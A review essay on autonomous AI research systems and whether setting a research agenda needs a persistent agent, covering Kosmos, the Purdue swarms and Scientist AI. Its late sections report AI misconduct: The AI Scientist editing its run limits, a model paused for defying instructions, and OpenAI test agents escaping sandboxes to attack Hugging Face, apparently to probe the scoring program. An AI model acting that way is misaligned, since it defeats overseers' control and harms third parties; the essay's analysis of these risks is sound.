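| Choosing the next experiment | Robin proposes, and people decide when to stop | Scientists | Software ranks candidates from the results |

The Chalmers yeast system automated the most steps, but its language model contributed the least to the scientific reasoning. Logic programming and regression produced the hypotheses, while GPT-4o mainly planned experiments and wrote instructions. Brunnsåker and colleagues say that ordinary rule-based programs could have replaced it in some steps. When they tried hypotheses with several conditions, the models sometimes got the direction of an effect wrong. Robin can move to a new disease when someone enters its name, which the yeast system cannot do, but it depends on people for every experiment.

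These systems have also completed only a few cycles of hypothesis and experiment. Robin's published case has two rounds of drug tests and one RNA experiment, and the Chalmers paper follows up one result with a new experiment. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the path from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal". Long runs are difficult in biology because each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of an answer.

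### What the cell tests can establish

None of the three systems has produced evidence from patients. A drug that works in a dish may fail in patients because it doesn't reach the right tissue, the body breaks it down, or it harms other organs. Ripasudil, for example, would have to reach the RPE at the back of the eye in a sufficient dose. Nature Asia reports that treatments from both Robin and Co-Scientist would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. The yeast findings don't face this problem, because the hypotheses were about yeast and were tested in yeast, but another laboratory still needs to repeat them.

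It is also hard to tell how much the systems improved on other ways of choosing drugs. Specialists chose five leukaemia drugs with Co-Scientist's help and three worked, but the study doesn't compare them with drugs that specialists picked without Co-Scientist or with drugs picked at random. That comparison matters because many compounds kill cultured cancer cells at a high enough dose. Robin's candidates had no comparison list either.

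Adding such a comparison would take little extra work in Robin's case. Once the cells are ready, its assay takes about four hours of treatment in 96-well plates. The team could add ten drugs chosen by an eye specialist and ten picked at random from approved drugs, and hide the source of each drug from the person running the assay. If Robin's drugs did better than both groups, that would show that its literature search and ranking help find active drugs.

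## How systems keep research going for days without direction

A system that works in code or on existing data doesn't have to wait for laboratory tests, so it can run hundreds of experiments in a few days. The difficulty is keeping them all part of one investigation.

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A run that lasts days produces far more text than fits, so the software has to shorten or drop the older parts. Suppose the forecaster's system finds on Monday that averaging soil moisture over a week makes its predictions worse. By Wednesday, the model may no longer have that result in its context and may try the same thing again. A long run therefore needs a record outside the model that agents can read. It also needs a rule for choosing the next step and a way to notice failures, such as a crashed program or two days spent on a bad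 idea.

### Loops that keep whatever scores better

Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, uses a simple loop. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and checks its score. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise, it restores the old code. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, on the website Garry's List, quotes Karpathy's description of accepted changes accumulating in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, so the loop leaves a record as it runs. At five minutes each, nearly 300 experiments fit into a day.

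The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it didn't see in training. A model that predicts text well needs fewer bits. The five-minute limit stops the agent from improving the score just by training for longer, but it also favours changes that help quickly over designs that learn slowly at first and end up better.

Karpathy chose the type of model, the score and the time limit, and the user writes the agent's instructions. The loop's goal would still be to lower that score even if it ran for a month.

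Such loops also get less productive as they go on. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) analysed public logs from AutoSOTA, a project whose loops start from the code of published machine-learning papers. In the first two iterations, 70% of the changes improved the score. From the sixth iteration on, 43% did, and the average gain from a helpful change had fallen from 3.6% to 0.3%.

Some decline is normal once the easy improvements are gone, but the models' judgment got worse too. Ji and Ding showed language models pairs of proposed changes from the logs and asked which change in each pair would help more. They asked about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted an answer only if the model picked the same change both times. These answers were correct 82.8% of the time at the start of a run, but 56.9% once three or more changes had succeeded, which is not far above guessing. Yet the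 models gave consistent answers on 85% of pairs, up from 76%.

Access to the loop's history helped the models, but the format mattered. They got 70.8% of their late answers right when they saw the full history of changes, 80.9% when they saw a summary of it, and 83.5% when they saw only the most similar past changes and whether each had worked. A system with a complete record still has to pick out the parts that bear on its next decision.

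### A store of one researcher's taste

Choosing a research direction is a much bigger decision than choosing the next change to a program. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe running a loop like Karpathy's on robot navigation at the California Institute of Technology. The loop kept refining whichever version was best, so they rebuilt it and tested whether access to one researcher's preferences would improve its choice of direction.

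A simulated four-legged robot has to cross a 30-metre square room without hitting cylindrical obstacles. A fixed program controls its legs, and the loop tries to improve a second program, which uses 64 laser distance readings to steer the robot. Training rooms contain about 36 obstacles on average. The tests use six levels of clutter, from about 9 obstacles to about 144, and the crowded rooms count most towards the score out of 100.

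The work runs in eleven parallel streams, each devoted to one family of methods or a combination of several. Before training starts, an agent fills in a card for each experiment with the reason for running it, the predicted result and the result that would prove the prediction wrong. No agent may change these entries later. After the test, other agents add the outcome, an explanation and an open question for the next experiment.

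The researcher's views on what is worth knowing, which arguments are convincing and which kinds of tuning are dull are stored in kkanbu, a knowledge graph (a network of linked statements). Agents consult it when they choose what to search for in the literature, which experiment to run, what to examine in the results and which open question to pursue. The team ran the whole loop twice, once with kkanbu and once with the same agents making these choices from the shared instructions alone.

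| | With kkanbu | Without kkanbu |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
| Completed experiments | 27 | 27 |
| Completed experiments that disproved their own prediction | 20 | 19 |
| Best score from training | 88.5 | 91.0 |
| Best score with an adjustment after training | 92.4 | None tried |

Both runs reported their failures honestly. In the run without kkanbu, one stream improved its score by 2.6 points but recorded its prediction as wrong, because the threshold on its card was 3 points. The team also audited the code of all 22 streams and found no rule violations.

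The run without kkanbu produced the best trained program, and it shows how results can shape the next question. Two experiments in a row disproved their predictions. The analysis traced the problem to the training data. The steering program learned by copying an expert, a path planner that could see the whole room, and in about 8.65 million recorded steps the expert had never moved sideways. The third experiment therefore added sidestepping and braking to the expert, and the retrained program scored 91.0.

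The run was also wasteful. Seven streams reached the same diagnosis of the expert before one acted on it, and three streams spent four experiments on the same braking reward. In the run with kkanbu, a failure in one stream influenced the design of another within a day. Kkanbu also led the loop to adjust the robot's behaviour after training, which the other run never tried. One adjustment, a filter that intervenes when the robot is heading for a collision, raised the score of an existing program from 87.5 to 92.4. The team picked the filter's setting as the best of five on the same tests, so part of this gain may be luck.

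Zhang and colleagues say that Kkanbu's numerical predictions were usually wrong and that its hypotheses held up no more often than those of the other run. They credit it with the breadth of the search and with carrying lessons between streams. A shared log of failed experiments might have carried those lessons without relying on anyone's taste.

A different researcher operated each run, so any difference between the two could come from the operators. The claim that the experiment cards prevent drift also needs a better test, because both runs used the cards and the only comparison is with the team's earlier loop, which didn't run alongside them. Isolating the effect of the cards would require running the same eleven streams without them.

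A run that uses kkanbu follows the preferences of the person whose views kkanbu contains, even if that person is absent. In the run without kkanbu, people had still chosen the score, the starting point of each stream and the rules about what the agents could change.

### Kosmos

Kosmos works on data that scientists have already collected. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) built it at the company Edison Scientific as a more general successor to Robin, which was mainly for drug research and shared little information between its agents. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and an objective, and it runs for up to 12 hours.

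In each cycle, Kosmos launches up to ten literature searches and data analyses in parallel. It summarizes each result in a shared record, which the team calls a structured world model, and uses it to choose the next cycle's tasks. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. The run ends when the system judges that it has met the objective. Kosmos then writes three or four reports in which every statement links to a paper or to the code behind it.

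In one run, Kosmos used data on gene activity in mouse brains to try to explain why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a brain region that Alzheimer's disease affects early, become vulnerable with age. It found that the gene *Atp10a* was more active in the vulnerable neurons of old mice than in more resilient ones. It learned from a literature search that the gene encodes a flippase, a protein that helps keep certain fats on the inner side of the cell membrane. Further analysis showed that the gene's activity in the vulnerable neurons fell with age, so Kosmos checked whether related genes made up for the loss and found that nine of them had declined as well. It then proposed that the neurons end up displaying a fat that prompts the brain's immune cells to eat them, and found that the genes for this response had become more active in the immune cells.

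Each step in this chain depended on the previous result, as a research agenda requires, though on a small scale. The team found the same pattern in another group's mouse data, where it was weaker, and a similar one in human data. These are all correlations. To show that losing flippases causes the damage, researchers would have to restore them in ageing mice and see whether more neurons survive.

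Experts checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports by repeating the analyses or searching the literature, without seeing the system's code or citations. The number of statements of each kind can be calculated from the published percentages and the total.

| Kind of statement | Statements checked | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 55 | 85.5% |
| Finding from the literature | 28 | 82.1% |
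| Interpretation that combines the two | 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 79.4% |

Mitchener and colleagues suggest that the interpretations are weaker because Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically important ones. The 58% accuracy rate for interpretations comes from only 19 statements, so the true rate could be between about 36% and 77%. The rate matters a lot in a long run because the next task usually depends on how Kosmos interpreted the last result. If each interpretation has a 58% chance of being right, three in a row will all be right only about 19% of the time. Later cycles may catch some of the errors, but the study doesn't show how often that happens because the experts checked only the finished reports.

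The team also reports that one 20-cycle run does about six months of a scientist's work, based on the average estimate from seven groups of collaborators. A separate calculation gave 4.1 months, assuming that a scientist would spend two hours on each analysis and 15 minutes on each of the 1,500 papers. An expert would probably skip most of those papers.

Collaborators said the number of valuable findings rose steadily up to 20 cycles. But in an Alzheimer's study that ran for 35 cycles, the team preferred the report from cycle 8 because it told a more coherent story. People still had to decide what the discovery was, and they wrote new titles and summaries based on that report. The system then produced a final version from these and the analyses of all 35 cycles.

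Scientists can't intervene while Kosmos is running, but the data limits its agenda because it can't fetch other public datasets to test an idea. Separate runs on the same data may make different discoveries, and the wording of the objective affects the direction of its research, as it did for Fujimura's agents.

### The Purdue swarms

Gusev and Bernal Neira gave their agents neither a dataset nor a specific objective. They had spent months building tools that guided agents through research step by step, with a person checking each result before the work moved on. They eventually decided that this structure was mostly slowing the models down. The procedure that replaced it has three parts:

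1. Describe the field or problem, what is in scope and what matters most.
2. Provide papers, software and computers, with permission to find or install more.
3. Ask for original and correct contributions, and tell the agents to keep going. A publishable result is a milestone, not a reason to stop.

The agents recorded their work in a repository of notes, proofs and code. An agent with no memory of the work had to review every result, and the agents had to correct any errors they found, including in older results. They also had to keep negative results and small findings. Unlike the robot-navigation loop, the swarms had no fixed sequence of stages.

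In one case, agents built a program that proves lower bounds for optimisation problems, meaning values that no solution can go below, and reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. A later audit by other agents found that the program checking the proofs had accepted invalid steps. The agents withdrew the claim, repaired the checker and rechecked the old proofs, and 188 passed. A new run then certified 203. None of the original bounds turned out to be false, but some of the proofs were invalid.

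Most runs used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and the earliest used GPT-5.6 Sol. They all ran on one machine through Claude Code and its OpenAI counterpart, Codex. Judging from the logs, thousands of agents took part. Agents running one company's model often checked the work of agents running the other's, so mistakes were less likely to go unnoticed than with a single model.

Four subscriptions together cost $800 a month. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that the same usage would have cost more than $15,000 over the first four weeks at pay-per-use prices. By late September 2026, the runs had taken a few weeks, mostly spent waiting for usage limits to reset. A run could fill an empty repository with notes in about a day and produce a paper draft within a few more hours.

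| Area | Potential papers or programmes | Complete drafts | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer nonlinear programming | 22 papers | 14 | 937 |
| Quantum interior-point methods | 15 papers | 5 | 567 |
| Molecular thermodynamics | 4 papers | 1 | 49 |
| Transport theory | 2 papers | 1 | 54 |
| Aggregation kinetics (how particles clump together) | 2 papers | 1 | 59 |
| Heterogeneous catalysis | 8 experimental programmes | None | 33 |

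The potential papers without complete drafts exist as notes or as parts of a longer summary. Most of the claimed results are modest, such as a sharper bound or an exact solution for a special case. A few are more ambitious, including a claimed disproof of a published conjecture about the mathematical approximations that optimisation programs use. The draft on that result includes a proof that Lean has checked.

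Gusev and Bernal Neira say that the scopes were their only scientific input. Even counting their influence on the topics, they gave their agents much less input than any other system in this section received. But it is hard to tell what the agents achieved with this freedom.

Most of the evidence about quality comes from the agents themselves. The two researchers have checked part of the output, but their account of the review gives no figure for how much. They have not yet confirmed that the Lean statements match the claims in the drafts. They consider most of the output solid research of ordinary importance, but they base this view on their own reading and, as they say, "on no measurement". Only the optimisation topics in the table are in their own field.

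The choice of fields also helped, because agents can test a theorem or a calculation on the same computer that produced it. In catalysis, where an answer requires a laboratory, they produced proposals, and nobody has run the experiments. The results might not carry over to fields where checking is slow.

Weeks of output also don't show that the agents pursued an agenda, since a swarm could produce the same table by attempting 45 unrelated problems once each. The released notes may include cases where one result led to a new problem, and looking for them would probably take much less time than checking every proof.

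Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 system that, like the swarms, worked without scientific input from people, in this case for six days in computational physics. It had a curated body of knowledge, and its results had to pass automatic checks, but the checks tested whether the numbers were consistent, not whether the conclusions were true.

### Six days on somebody else's question

An agent that chooses its own problems can drop the ones it can't solve, so its output may hide many failures. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, let it work for six days, and had that paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. In this "shadow evaluation," the agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

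The two questions came from papers submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference. One was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a prediction model was trained on. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both, using a general-purpose agent program called OpenClaw. Each run had $3,000 to spend on the model, a separate budget for computing and full access to the web. The agents could also have other AI systems review their drafts.

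Without help, the agents searched the literature, repaired failing computers and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled those the human teams had started with, but they gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1, both clear rejections.

The agents gave up on their best ideas too early. In the persona run, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. In the other run, it ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours with small tests on artificial data, then argued that no detector of this kind could work. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called that "a huge leap". Both agents tried their most ambitious hypothesis first, so rejecting ideas on weak evidence left them with the least interesting ones.

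The agents' main problem was responding to failure rather than noticing it. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that human reviewers made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have started over with a new approach, since both had plenty of time and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

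The agents also lost track of their instructions. Both final papers exceeded the page limit, and one agent never used the best reviewing tool available to it. A software bug forced OpenClaw to restart its session 14 times in one run and five times in the other, and it lost context each time. The run with fewer restarts had the same failures, so Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the bug explains the result.

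The team repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly. It found a real dataset with the right kind of change, whereas the first agent had mostly used artificial ones, but it still reported a negative result and made no new contribution.

People intervened in the main runs to fix the bug, extend the five-day deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. None of this was scientific direction. But the evaluation required a paper, and an agent allowed to report that it had no good answer might have behaved differently.

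The study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers. Some reviewers are also co-authors of the study and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The agents' failure to use their time is easier to verify, because the logs show when each approach began and ended.

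These results don't contradict those of Gusev and Bernal Neira, whose agents mostly used newer models, worked in theoretical fields and could choose problems that suited them. Those agents also haven't faced the same test, since experts haven't graded most of their output. The comparison would be fairer if researchers who recently published optimisation papers reviewed a random sample of the swarm's drafts. Giving the swarm's models the two shadow questions would be a harder test.

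### What AI companies report about their own agents

AI companies can use their newest models on their own research before anyone else has access. Outsiders can't check most of what the companies report. According to Kirgis and colleagues, for example, OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. The 81-page document that accompanied the models doesn't mention this.

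Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, cites METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems handle long tasks. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. This refers to how long the task would take a skilled person, not how long the model ran, and a person had chosen the task.

A measure of research judgment would be more relevant here. Citing a post by Anthropic, gentic.news reports that the company compared the next steps its models proposed in research sessions with the steps people had chosen. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This suggests progress on the kind of decision that the agents in the shadow evaluation got wrong, but choosing the next step in a session is easier than deciding after three days that the whole approach has failed. The site also reports that Claude's success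 rate on the hardest open-ended tasks was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points. This appears to be the measure for which, according to Kirgis and colleagues, a language model judged success.

Anthropic expects people to keep deciding the direction of research for now, while AI makes the work much more efficient, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Human review of code has already become the company's bottleneck.

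People also set the target in the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher (2026), a project in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Parallel agents look for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, and a program scores the trained model. Kirgis and colleagues list this task, along with Karpathy's loop, among those that a program can verify. The agents reportedly did better than people in a limited comparison.

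In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system able to complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported the same month that people had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

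In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Work counts as led by Claude even though people supervise it, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The increase is large enough that the way the company works has probably changed. However, the figure describes who carried out the work, and a person may still have chosen every project.

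## Whether setting a research agenda requires a persistent autonomous agent

An agent that can work on research for days could also spend that time on things nobody asked for. If a system that only answers questions could produce new science, people wouldn't need to give a powerful model tools, time and a goal. If open-ended research does need a system that acts, people who want the results will have to accept some of this risk or find ways to limit it.

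Writers on AI safety call a system that only informs people a "tool AI". Holden Karnofsky, who popularised the idea, used the example of Google Maps, which calculates and displays the best route and lets the driver decide whether to take it. An agent would calculate the route and then drive the car. Karnofsky argued that programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the action, so a very capable AI could stay a tool.

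### The case for agency

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern disagreed in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, since revised). One of Gwern's arguments is that a system that chooses what to look at next learns more from the same number of observations than one given a fixed set of data.

Suppose a chemical kills yeast above some dose between 0 and 1,024 units, and a biologist wants to find that dose to within one unit. If she has to choose all her doses in advance, she needs about a thousand cultures. If she can choose each dose after seeing the previous result, she tests 512 first, then 256 or 768, and keeps halving the range, so she needs only ten. Gwern cites results for a simple problem of this kind, in which the number of measurements grows in proportion to 1/ε with fixed data but only to log(1/ε) with chosen data, where ε is the error the researcher will tolerate.

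Gwern applies the same reasoning to many choices in an AI system, such as which examples to train on and how long to work on a problem. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from human games, and it became superhuman only after it played against itself and reached positions that were not in those games. A research system that learns only from published papers probably has similar gaps, because the literature contains no results from experiments that nobody has run.

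Gwern also argues that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it should perform at least as well as a tool on any task. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Even if agents are at least as capable as tools, they could be less safe, because an agent that can behave like a tool might not do so.

Gwern's other main argument is economic. If people's decisions take up a share h of the time a process needs, speeding up everything else can make it at most 1/h times as fast. For example, a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half of the delay can at most double its speed. In research, a person who took five minutes to approve each experiment would halve the speed of Karpathy's loop, where experiments last five minutes, but would hardly slow a cell experiment that lasts several days. The pressure to remove people is therefore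 strongest in fields such as machine learning, where experiments run on computers.

The learning argument shows that research goes faster when each result influences the next experiment, but this is not enough to establish Gwern's conclusion. The halving procedure in the yeast example needs only a few lines of code, and a person can carry out every test. Choosing the next observation is also very different from acting freely in the world. Research clearly needs feedback, but people can supply it when experiments are slow enough.

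### A scientist that only explains and predicts

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system built around this kind of feedback. They worry that today's training methods, which reward AI systems for outcomes or teach them to imitate people, could produce agents with goals that their developers did not intend. Such agents might try to avoid shutdown, for example, because staying switched on helps with almost any other goal.

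The proposal divides agency into three properties: affordances (the actions a system can take), goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes in the world to others), and intelligence (knowledge and the ability to reason with it). Bengio and colleagues argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing one would prevent most of the ways people could lose control. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and its only action would be to calculate probabilities.

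It would have two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the data in terms of causes and effects. An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The system weighs each theory by how well it fits the data and how simple it is:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−L)

Here L is the number of bits needed to write the theory down. If two theories fit the data equally well and one needs ten more bits, the longer one gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight. The system keeps every theory that still has a reasonable weight, so it doesn't commit to one explanation too early.

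It then looks for experiments that would separate the remaining theories, measuring each by its information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty after seeing the result. Uncertainty, in bits, is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each theory.

Suppose the forecaster has two equally likely theories about why days after rain are cooler than her model predicts. Either evaporation absorbs heat, or leftover cloud blocks the sun. Her uncertainty is 1 bit. Measuring more days after rain would not reduce it, because both theories predict that they will be cool. Measuring only cloudless days after rain would help if, for example, the chance that they are cooler than predicted is 90% under the evaporation theory and 10% under the cloud theory. Whichever result she gets, the probability of one theory rises to 90% and the other falls to 10%. Her uncertainty drops to about 0.47 bits, a gain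 of about 0.53 bits.

There are far too many possible experiments to calculate the gain for each one, so Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to estimate it, using invented cases. For each case, the system picks a possible experiment and a theory, then generates a result that the theory would lead to. A second network learns to propose experiments with a high estimated gain, and another copy of Scientist AI screens them for danger. People then run or simulate the chosen experiments and add the results to the data, and the cycle repeats.

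Scientist AI would have no memory between queries, so the same question with the same inputs would always get the same answer. The investigation would still build on earlier results because the data accumulate. Kosmos and the Purdue swarms also keep their records outside the model, but their agents read those records and act on them without a person in between.

### What the proposal leaves open

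The 2025 paper sets out a research plan and doesn't report a working system. Its strongest safety claims hold only as computing power grows without limit. A real network would approximate the right probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues discuss how to handle the resulting errors.

Information gain also covers only part of a research agenda. It ranks experiments by how well they separate theories, but a person has to decide which theories are worth separating. An experiment could remove a lot of uncertainty about something nobody cares about. Bengio and colleagues would probably see this human role as an advantage, but it means Scientist AI would not choose its own research area.

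Someone could also turn Scientist AI into an agent without changing the model. Bengio and colleagues describe a script that asks it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, and includes the result in the next question. They suggest that a second copy of the system could block dangerous answers, but say that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties. Gwern raises a related problem with tools in general, which is that the more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them.

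Another dispute is whether a very capable system would stay without goals. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Scientist AI's training is meant to avoid this by teaching the system to explain a fixed set of data, with no reward for changing the world. Whether a system trained this way could match the best agents at research is an open empirical question, though Gwern's argument implies that it would fall behind.

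### How three existing arrangements compare

Co-Scientist is the closest of the existing systems to a tool that scientists consult. Some of the drugs it proposed worked against leukaemia cells in the laboratory, but scientists chose the goal, ran the tests and decided what followed. Robin went further by using the laboratory results to propose more drugs. These cases show that a system can contribute to research without controlling any equipment, and that people can relay results to it. Each investigation lasted only a round or two, so they don't show how well this arrangement would work over longer ones.

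The AI Scientist and ScientistTwo run their own experiments, but in an order that people fixed. The AI Scientist wrote a paper that scored above a workshop's acceptance threshold, and ScientistTwo improved on most of the published methods that people gave it. People also chose the workshop theme and the measures of success. The ability to run experiments clearly helped both systems, since a program can test hundreds of variants overnight, but neither needed to set its own agenda to get these results.

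The Purdue swarms had the most freedom. They wrote 22 complete paper drafts. People set the scope and chose which topics to write up, and they still have to judge most of the work. The drafts are the best evidence so far that a long-running agent can pursue a broad agenda, but the strength of that evidence depends on how good they are.

Mathematics has a stronger example of long, independent work, but a person chose the target. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about 60 other agents in the attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. Human mathematicians then condensed the argument, and a proof assistant checked it. A system that gave one answer to one question would probably not have got as far. Even so, this kind of work needs few affordances, because a mathematical agent can do nearly everything on a computer with no outside connection.

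No published study seems to have compared agents that choose each new problem themselves with agents that list options after each result for a person to choose from. Researchers could give both groups the same models, scope and budget, then have experts rate the papers without knowing which group produced them. If the ratings were equal, the agents' freedom to choose would have added little except speed.

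### Long operation, free choice and goals

Existing systems have different combinations of three properties: running for a long time, choosing questions freely, and having goals of their own. People arguing about autonomous research often treat these as a single property.

| System | Works for days without direction | Chooses its questions | Source of its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | One reported run took two days | No, it proposes answers to a scientist's question | The scientist |
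| Karpathy's loop | Yes, if left running | No, it tries to improve one score | Karpathy |
| Fujimura's agents | No, less than 12 hours for a draft | Yes, within an area | Fujimura's instructions |
| The Purdue swarms | Yes, for weeks with interruptions | Yes, within a scope | The standing instruction |
| Scientist AI (proposed) | No, each query starts afresh | No | It would have no goal |

Length and freedom are separate design choices, so a team worried about safety could limit one and keep the other.

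The word "goal" has two meanings here. In the sense that Bengio and colleagues use, a chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. By that standard, the first four systems in the table are all goal-directed, but people gave them their goals. In the second sense, a system has a goal of its own, which nobody gave it and which it continues to pursue against instructions. None of the research results described so far required such a goal. The swarms kept working because they were instructed to.

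A system that pursues a goal set by people is a difficult intermediate case, because it has to work out the steps itself and some of them may be ones that people would have forbidden. Bengio and colleagues call aims that serve a larger goal "instrumental goals". For example, a research agent might seek more computing time because its experiment needs it. It could cause harm this way without any lasting purpose of its own.

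### When systems exceeded their limits

The first version of The AI Scientist changed the limits its developers had set on its runs. In 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after the model acted against instructions.

The AI Scientist case is easy to explain without a hidden goal. If a system's task is to get an experiment to finish and it can edit the code that stops the experiment, changing that code is a quick way to succeed. Limits should therefore be placed where the system can't change them. The AI Scientist followed a fixed pipeline and had little say over its research area, so restricting the agenda does not by itself prevent this kind of behaviour.

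OpenAI's pause shows that a model can ignore instructions during real work at an AI developer, and that the company considered this serious enough to stop using the model. It doesn't show that the model had goals unrelated to its task, or how often research agents behave this way.

Longer runs give a system more opportunities to do something forbidden. Suppose each step an agent takes has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being an unauthorised action. A run of 100 steps would include at least one such action about 1% of the time, and a run of 10,000 steps about 63% of the time. Nobody knows the real rate, and it probably varies by task, but the calculation shows why a company might allow short runs of a model and pause long ones.

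The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was much larger. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking an internal cybersecurity test in sandboxes, environments meant to isolate them. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe how the agents exploited a service they could reach from the sandboxes, got onto the internet and used the service as a message board. Investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the board, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI said the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". METR concluded in its August 2026 investigation that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's scoring program worked, which suggests that the agents were still pursuing their assigned task.

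This case weakens the idea that a research agent is safe as long as it stays inside a computer, because that safety depends on the sandbox containing it. The case also inspired the Purdue experiment. Gusev and Bernal Neira saw that the agents in the attack had coordinated their work for days, and wondered what similar agents would do with a problem worth solving. They hoped to use the same persistence that had made the agents dangerous.

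### What the builders say

Jeff Clune, a lead author of the paper on The AI Scientist, wants systems like it to develop into communities of AI agents whose discoveries build on their earlier ones, in a process that might never end. He describes this in UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research*, published in March 2026. His co-author Shengran Hu hopes that such a system could use its discoveries to get better at making new ones.

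Clune says this would take more research, and the published system doesn't do it. A community like this would need to run for a long time and choose its own questions, but people could still set its overall purpose. It would also be hard to supervise, since each discovery would build on earlier ones that people might not have checked. In the paper, Yamada and colleagues warn that automated research could lead to unethical or dangerous experiments, and they call for more work on keeping open-ended AI safe.

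Ross King, whose group built Adam and the Chalmers yeast system, sees AI scientists as collaborators. In the article by Wik, he and his co-author Ievgeniia Tiukova say that autonomous AI will "for now" add to scientists' work by taking over routine cycles of hypothesis and experiment. King leaves research priorities and ethical oversight to people. His own system worked this way. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments* reports that the researchers selected hypotheses about five amino acids from candidates covering 16. If so, people narrowed the options before the robots started.

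*Nature* took a stronger position in May 2026, when it published the Co-Scientist and Robin papers alongside an editorial titled "Why AI cannot do good science without humans" (listed in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). *Γιατί η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη δεν μπορεί να κάνει καλή επιστήμη*, an article on the Greek news site Dnews with nearly the same title, makes a similar case. It notes that, for both systems, people set the questions, judged the hypotheses and checked the results. It attributes this to the nature of science, which depends on judgment, doubt and experience, rather than to a weakness of the technology.

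The article correctly describes how people used the two systems, but that doesn't show that science must work this way. Both teams designed their systems to work with scientists, so human involvement was partly a design choice. The Purdue swarms already work with much less human involvement.

In *Does science need autonomous AI?*, Hosseini (2026) asks whether researchers need autonomous tools and suggests that these tools may do more harm than slower, human-centred science. AlphaFold supports part of this argument, because it changed biology without choosing a question or running an experiment. But it had a well-defined problem and a large body of data that people had spent decades collecting, so it is weaker evidence about fields where researchers still have to work out what the problem is.
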